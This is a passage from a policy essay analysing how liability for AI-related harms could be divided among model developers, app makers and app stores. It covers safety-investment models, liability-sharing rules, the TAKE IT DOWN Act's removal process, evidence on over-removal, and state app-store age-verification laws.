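*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer serving several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI model to answer customers. In this setting, minimum safety rules for either the developer or the firms raise safety, and weak rules don't reduce it. Laufer and colleagues reached a different result, which Tsoy attributes partly to their simpler treatment of costs and their omission of competition between downstream firms.

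The timing of safety investment may also matter. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests in safety before it negotiates its fees, so a safer AI model can earn it more. It may still invest too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of that safety. Strict rules also cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, but not catastrophes.

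A weak rule for app makers could lower safety, but this is far from certain. Neither model suggests that a minimum standard for developers would lower it.

### When the second company can only block

An app store doesn't adapt the product, so although it can refuse an unsafe app, it can't make the app safer itself. Neither paper models a store, though Laufer and colleagues' payoffs are easy to modify to include one.

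Suppose one company trains the model and makes the app. It earns 1 for each unit of safety, and its cost is the square of the safety level. With no duty on the store, the company chooses a safety level of 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.25. If the store must refuse anything below 0.9, the company raises safety to 0.9, because it would still make a profit of 0.09. This kind of backfiring disappears because the company can't leave the safety work to the store.

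A store rule can also backfire if the company can sell its app elsewhere. Suppose it could sell the app through a website and keep 70% of its revenue. It would then choose a safety level of 0.35 and earn about 0.12, more than the 0.09 it would earn by complying. The store's rule would therefore cut safety from 0.5 to 0.35. A store minimum of 0.8 would avoid this, because the company would earn 0.16 by staying in the store.

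If a store caught only 30% of substandard apps, a company that ignored the standard could expect to keep 70% of its revenue, so it would again choose 0.35. A duty on stores therefore needs tests that work and a standard that doesn't push too many lawful apps out of the store.

The original problem returns when the developer and the app maker are separate companies. If the store refuses apps below 0.9, the app maker is in the same position as under a legal minimum of 0.9, and the developer can again leave all the safety work to the app maker. This is a reason to combine store duties with developer duties, at least for apps built on another company's model.

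If a recommender system ranked safer apps higher, so that each unit of safety earned the company 1.4 instead of 1, the company would choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.5. This only works if the recommender can measure safety, which is difficult.

Nudify apps don't fit any of these calculations, because their makers have no safety effort to withdraw. A store can only keep them out.

### Could strict developer duties make others careless?

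In Laufer and colleagues' model, the app maker doesn't cut its own safety work when the developer has to do more, as critics of developer duties could fear app makers and distributors would if they assumed the AI model was already safe. If the developer in the table had to reach 0.8, the app maker would still add 0.5, for a final level of 1.3.

That result depends on customers always paying for more safety. Suppose they pay nothing for safety above 1.0. The app maker would then add only 0.2 to the developer's 0.8, and the final level would stay at 1.0. The rule would shift some of the safety work from the app maker to the developer without making the product safer or less safe.

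The danger is greater with distributors, because they need to catch failures that the developer's safeguards miss. A store that had accepted the safeguards in Grok's own app as proof that Grok was safe would have approved Uncensored AI, which used Grok to make a topless picture. A developer's compliance also doesn't show that an open-weight model is safe after someone has removed its safeguards. The law should therefore not accept a developer's tests as a substitute for a store's own.

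### Sharing the bill

Making a distributor liable can weaken safety at another layer even when the distributor can't change the product. Suppose a $60,000 safeguard would prevent an accident that costs $100,000. A seller who would have to pay the full cost buys the safeguard. If the distributor has to pay half, the seller risks only $50,000 and doesn't buy it.

*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models a platform that can choose how to share liability with its sellers. The platform takes on none, because accepting liability would reduce the sellers' spending on safety. Forcing it to accept some can help or hurt consumers, and is more likely to help when the platform has competitors or little market power. Liability also encourages a platform to screen out sellers who couldn't pay for the harm they cause.

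*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) considers a platform that pays only for the harm left over when a seller's money runs out. If an app maker with $10,000 causes $100,000 of harm, it loses all its money and the platform pays the other $90,000. The app maker has as much reason to be careful as before, and the platform gains a reason to inspect apps and block dangerous ones. If sellers can pay in full, platform liability is unnecessary. On this reasoning, an app store should be liable for harm caused by a tiny app maker's product but not by OpenAI's.

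American courts already have a stronger rule for cases with several wrongdoers. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect all the damages from any one of them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a victim loses $100,000 and the jury assigns 1% of the fault to the victim, 1% to a rich defendant and 98% to a poorer one.

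If each defendant pays only its own share and the poorer one has nothing, the victim collects $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. As a compromise, many states hold a defendant liable for the full amount only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%.

Suppose the rich defendant is an app store and the poorer one makes an AI diet app that gave dangerous advice. Section 230 might block the claim against the store, but if it didn't, joint liability would protect the injured user and give the store a strong reason to check diet apps. It might also lead the store to reject harmless apps from small companies, since the store would be paying for those companies' mistakes. The app maker would have little extra reason to be careful, because it doesn't have the money to pay more in damages.

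Nguyen and colleagues also asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI system itself. A court can't make software pay, so the researchers then told the jurors to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. The jurors moved some of the AI's blame to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the share is calculated.

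In the $100,000 example, each percentage point of responsibility shifted to the victim costs the victim $1,000. The victim also goes uncompensated for any share shifted to a user with no money, unless the company is jointly liable. The researchers therefore suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Their experiment didn't include an app store or social platform, so it only weakly supports extending the rule to distributors.

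*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. For a small diet app, these criteria would assign liability to different companies, because the app maker can fix the advice but the store can afford to compensate the user.

### Contracts that pass on responsibility

Companies may be able to undo the law's division of liability by contract. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $60,000 and an app maker to pay $40,000. If the app maker has agreed to indemnify the developer, meaning to cover its losses, the app maker may have to reimburse the $60,000. The developer then loses nothing and has less reason to fix its model, even if nobody else can fix it. If the app maker goes bankrupt before reimbursing the developer, the developer has to bear its own share.

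Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and the companies that deploy their models to settle such matters by contract, since both are usually corporations. That is reasonable for OpenAI and Microsoft, but a three-person app company is in a much weaker position because it can only accept a large developer's standard terms or look for another model. An app store could write a similar clause into its own terms.

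*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several companies can each reduce a harm, any that face no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability among the layers of an AI system.

Colorado is at least a partial exception. Its SB 26-189, enacted in May 2026, covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems influence. The law divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility, and voids contract terms that would indemnify a company for its own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

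Suppose an employer's screening software unlawfully rejects a job applicant, and a court sets her damages at $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the employer. The developer owes $70,000 and can't use its contract to make the employer pay that share. But Finnegan notes that the law creates no joint and several liability beyond what already exists, so if the employer is bankrupt and no other law helps her, the applicant can't collect the employer's $30,000. The developer owes nothing if the employer used the software in a way the developer didn't intend, which gives developers a reason to describe intended uses narrowly.

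## What distributor duties cost in wrongful removals, privacy and concentrated power

Liability can also make a company too careful. A review site, for example, might delete a patient's complaint rather than risk a lawsuit from the dentist. The site loses almost nothing by deleting the review, and most of the loss falls on the patient and people looking for a dentist.

### Why a platform removes too much

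Suppose a platform receives 1,000 complaints about intimate pictures, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are false (all figures here are invented). Ignoring a genuine complaint costs the platform $1,000 on average, because a regulator makes it pay $50,000 one time in 50. Deleting a lawful picture costs it $1, and having an employee review a complaint costs $5.

| What the platform does | Cost to the platform | Lawful pictures deleted |
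|---|---|---|
| Ignores every complaint | $950,000 | 0 |
| Reviews every complaint and makes no mistakes | $5,000 | 0 |
| Deletes every picture without looking | $50 | 50 |

Deleting everything is by far the cheapest choice for the platform. It would leave an unreviewed picture up only if it thought the complaint had less than about a 0.1% chance of being genuine. If each wrongful deletion does $500 of harm to the uploader and audience, reviewing the complaints would cost the platform $5,000 and prevent $25,000 of harm, but the platform would get back only $50.

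The example shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. A real platform that kept deleting lawful posts would lose users, so $1 may be too low.

### The Take It Down Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act creates this incentive for intimate images, including AI-made ones. According to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026. The person shown in an image can send a notice, or authorize someone else to send it. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists what it must contain:

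- a signature, which can be electronic
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual
- contact details

The platform must remove the reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, though Orrick notes that some of the law's requirements remain uncertain. According to the National Law Review, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggests using hashes to stop removed images from reappearing. This spares victims from reporting every copy, but it also means that a false notice that succeeds affects the copies too.

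Critics object that someone who sends a false notice under the TAKE IT DOWN Act risks very little. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 lets people sue a sender who knowingly misrepresents a claim, and lets the uploader send a counter-notice to get the material restored. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard, and it protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, supported criminal penalties for people who share such images but warned that people could misuse the removal process.

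A jealous former partner could, for example, claim to represent an adult performer and report the pictures she sells. The platform would have two days to find out whether she had authorized him. A false notice about a news photograph should be easier to reject, but only if a reviewer looks at the photograph and sees that it isn't an intimate image.

The FTC has mostly issued warnings and guidance. It wrote to major platforms on 11 May. Nine days later, MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reported letters to 12 companies offering nudify tools. In September, the FTC told victims what to do when a platform misses the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced a penalty against any platform under the removal rule.

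The FTC's complaint site accepts reports about platforms that ignored valid removal requests or provide no way to submit them (FTC, 2026). Neither category covers an uploader whose lawful picture was removed, so the complaints will provide little evidence about wrongful removals. No reliable count of false notices seems to exist yet.

### What happened under older laws

Researchers have studied copyright notices for much longer. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of more than 1,800 DMCA removal requests from 108 million made over six months, nearly all to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests targeted material that clearly didn't match the copyrighted work. In all, about 30% raised some question about their validity.

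The study assessed removal requests, not Google's decisions about them, so the 30% is not a rate of wrongful removal, though people sometimes cite it as one. Some of the questions concerned a request's form, or whether a copyright exception might apply, so many of the targets may still have infringed copyright.

In 2004, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested removals directly. It posted an out-of-copyright text from 1871 with ten internet providers, then complained about it from a free email account under an invented name. Seven took it down. This is good evidence that some companies deleted material without checking, but ten tests from 2004 are weak evidence about Instagram or TikTok.

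Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, looked likely to cause mass deletion. From January 2018, large social platforms had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and faced fines of up to €50 million. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt (2018) collected the platforms' first reports in *Germany's NetzDG*:

| Platform, first half of 2018 | Items reported | Removed or blocked |
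|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 11% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27% |

These companies didn't delete everything that people reported, probably in part because the fines were for systematic failures, so a single wrong decision to leave a post up carried little risk. But the figures don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful. They also leave out posts that platforms removed under their own rules without a NetzDG complaint. Facebook's total was low partly because its complaint form was hard to find, and Germany fined the company €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints.

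A later study found that most deleted comments were legal, but it doesn't show that NetzDG caused the deletions. In 2024, the Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, tracked comments that disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Legal experts judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the country and platform. But the researchers couldn't see whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and platforms also delete plenty of legal spam.

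The threat of liability can make companies overreact even when the law is rarely enforced. The clearest example comes from the United States, where Congress passed FOSTA in 2018 and exposed websites to more liability for prostitution and sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its entire American personals section two days after the Senate vote, before the president had signed the bill, so people looking for lawful dates lost the service as well. In 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once.

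The evidence on FOSTA's harm to sex workers is weaker. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online for *Erased* (2020). Of these, 72% reported greater economic instability after the law, and 34% reported more violence from clients. The respondents chose to take part, and the survey had no comparison group. The FBI had also seized Backpage, a major site for sex advertisements, five days before FOSTA became law, so the survey can't separate the law's effect from that of losing Backpage.

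Together, these studies support a narrower claim than critics often make. Companies delete too much when checking is expensive and the deleted material earns them little, and they may close a whole service if the risk seems large enough. But a short deadline and a heavy fine don't always lead to mass deletion, especially if the law punishes only repeated failures.

### Age checks at the app store

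A newer group of laws makes app stores check their users instead of the apps. Under Texas's SB 2420, the process works like this:

1. The store verifies the age category of everyone who wants to download an app: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.
2. If the user is under 18, the store links the account to a parent's. It must also verify that this adult has legal authority over the child.
3. The parent sees the age rating that the app's maker chose, with the reasons for it, and approves or refuses that one download. The parent can't approve several at once.
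4. The store passes the child's age category and the parent's decision to the app's maker.
5. If the app changes significantly, the parent has to approve it again.

Supporters see this partly as a way to protect children from AI companions. If a chatbot company knows from the store that a user is 14, it can't claim ignorance when the chatbot starts a sexual conversation. But requiring parents to approve changes could be a nuisance, because AI apps change so often. A teenager using a chatbot for homework might lose access when it adds an image generator, until a parent approves the change.

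Several states have passed such laws, and a similar bill is before Congress:

| Law | Main duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 2420 | Age checks and a parent's consent for each download | In force while an appeal continues |
| Utah, SB 142 | Similar to Texas | Key duties delayed until 6 May 2027 |
| Louisiana | Similar to Texas | Due to start on 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama, HB 161 | Age checks and a parent's consent | Starts on 1 January 2027; a trade group has sued |
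| California, AB 1043 | Ask for an age when someone sets up a device, and pass an age range to apps | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal App Store Accountability Act | Duties on stores and app makers | Not law; cleared a House committee by 26 votes to 23 |

The Louisiana date comes from the law firm Alston & Bird, but on 6 July *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026) still described Louisiana's law as not yet in effect.

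California's version is much milder. The person setting up the device states the user's age, with no identity document and no approval of individual downloads. This reveals less about users, but a child who sets up his own phone can lie about his age.

Distributors are lobbying to move duties under these laws onto one another. Everett (2026) reports in *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* that Meta, X and Snap supported Alabama's bill while Apple and Google opposed it. A social platform benefits when another company has to check its users' ages. The app makers' trade group ACT, which gets much of its funding from Apple, prefers a rival federal bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act. In *ACT The App Association Slams Advancement of Risky App Store Accountability Act* (2026), ACT warns that the App Store Accountability Act would make small companies collect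 and store sensitive data about users' ages.

### The dispute over privacy and speech

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, has led the court challenges. CCIA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Utah's law, objects that everyone would have to prove their age before downloading "a single app". Even an adult who wanted a weather app or a newspaper would have to comply. Checking a parent's legal authority could require even more sensitive documents, such as custody papers after a divorce.

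In December 2025, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law. He compared it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door and requiring a parent's consent before a teenager could enter. He applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law restricting speech to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly drawn. He chose that test partly because the law exempts apps from some non-profits that run college entrance tests but not newspaper apps, and he concluded that this treated speech differently according to its subject.

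The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, disagreed in June 2026. CCIA's *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) reproduces both rulings. The appeals court reasoned that downloading an app is mainly a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. A child must also accept terms of service, which may waive the right to sue. Texas therefore needed to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children.

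The court considered the burden on stores minimal because they can use any "commercially reasonable" method to check ages. The law also requires them to collect only the personal data they need and to encrypt it when they send it.

This was a preliminary decision about whether Texas could enforce the law during the appeal, and one of the three judges agreed with the result without joining the reasoning. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July, without comment. *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026) describes the Fifth Circuit's August hearing on the appeal itself. The outcome may depend on how the law classifies app stores. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

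Utah has made its App Store Act harder to challenge. Companies usually contest a law in advance by suing the official who enforces it, but Utah removed its attorney general's power to enforce the act and left enforcement to private lawsuits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) then dropped its case. McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* explains that companies may now have to wait until someone sues them before they can challenge the act.

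Supporters can reasonably reply that one check by a store may be less intrusive than separate checks by 40 apps. That depends on the apps accepting the store's answer instead of asking for documents themselves. Every adult also has to give up some privacy to go through the check, while the safety benefit depends on accurate age ratings. The Texas law lets a store rely in good faith on the rating an app's maker supplies, so a rating as wrong as DreamFace's could mislead parents too.

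### More power for two companies

Stanciuc's *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check* (2026) describes Apple and Google as "the internet's age gate". A duty to test AI apps would give the two companies more power, because they would also decide which AI tools were safe enough to offer on most phones.

Distributors may decide badly or inconsistently. In 2023, Apple held up an update to the email app BlueMail because its ChatGPT-based writing feature might produce content unsuitable for children. The app's maker complained that Apple had approved similar apps without the same restriction. Apple and Google also offer their own AI tools, so they could use a safety rule as an excuse to delay a competitor.

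The Texas law already gives built-in software an advantage, since it doesn't apply to apps that come with the phone. A 16-year-old could use an assistant that Apple had installed, but would need a parent's approval to download a rival chatbot.

A few powerful stores are also easy for governments to pressure. In October 2025, the US attorney general demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple did so without a court order. Officials argued that the app endangered agents, while its maker considered it protected speech. iPhone users in the United States have few ways to install an app that Apple has removed from its store.

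EU competition law is reducing the control over apps that distributor duties rely on. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones. Apple can take measures that are strictly necessary to protect the phone and its operating system, but this doesn't include a general power to reject apps for their content. In February 2025, a pornography app became available on European iPhones through a rival store, over Apple's objections. The developer of a nudify app could try to distribute it the same way.

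Holding each app store responsible for its own listings seems better than holding Apple responsible for every app on an iPhone, which would give Apple a good argument for controlling its rivals' stores. If each store is responsible for itself, competition can continue. Developers of harmful apps will look for the least careful store, but a regulator can punish that store without giving Apple authority over the others.

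Small stores would still need help with the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an age-check system costs $2 million a year to run, whatever the store's size. A store with 100 million users would pay 2 cents per user, and one with 50,000 users would pay $40. The Texas law applies to any service that distributes apps to mobile users, and its definition doesn't exempt small stores. A shared public checking service or a size threshold would reduce the problem, but with a threshold, makers of harmful apps could move to the exempt stores.

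### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy for a wrongful removal is an appeal. Copyright law already allows uploaders to appeal by sending a counter-notice, but Urban and her colleagues found that they rarely do. Many don't know about counter-notices or fear provoking a lawsuit. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec (2022) tested an alternative in a laboratory experiment, in which uploaders could take a dispute to an independent body and the platform paid the fee if it lost. Platforms made fewer wrongful removals, and uploaders challenged more of them. Volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from a company like Meta, but the fee addresses the right problem because it makes wrongful removals expensive for the platform.

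Intimate images should stay down during an appeal, because a few more days online could do a victim lasting harm. An adult performer, for example, could appeal by sending a signed release and get her picture back once someone had checked the release.

Penalties for false notices have done little under copyright law. In 2007, Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, sued over the notice, and the case settled after more than ten years. It is hard to prove that a sender didn't believe their own claim. Tougher penalties would frighten genuine victims, who may worry about making a mistake on the form. Limiting penalties to people who knowingly lie or repeatedly send false notices would avoid most of that risk.

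A law could also penalize platforms for wrongful removals. In the earlier example, a $200 penalty for each one would make deleting everything cost about $10,000, twice as much as reviewing the complaints. But if reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of the 950 genuine complaints, the platform would expect to pay another $9,500 in penalties for leaving those pictures up, and deleting everything would again be cheaper. The law would therefore also have to lower the penalty for a single honest mistake in leaving a picture up.

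That is the argument for duties about systems and processes, like those in the EU's Digital Services Act. The KIDS Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 267 votes to 117 in June, similarly requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), some opponents consider that standard too weak, while free-speech groups think the bill gives officials too much power over the design of online services. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation expects that platforms would start checking ages to avoid liability, though the bill doesn't explicitly require it.

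NetzDG's removal rates fit the idea that platforms delete less when the law tolerates individual mistakes, but the rates can't prove it because Germany had no comparison group. The FTC could collect better evidence by requiring large platforms to give independent reviewers a random sample of the images they removed under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, with strict privacy protections. The reviewers could then contact the uploaders and the people who sent the notices to estimate how many removals were wrong.
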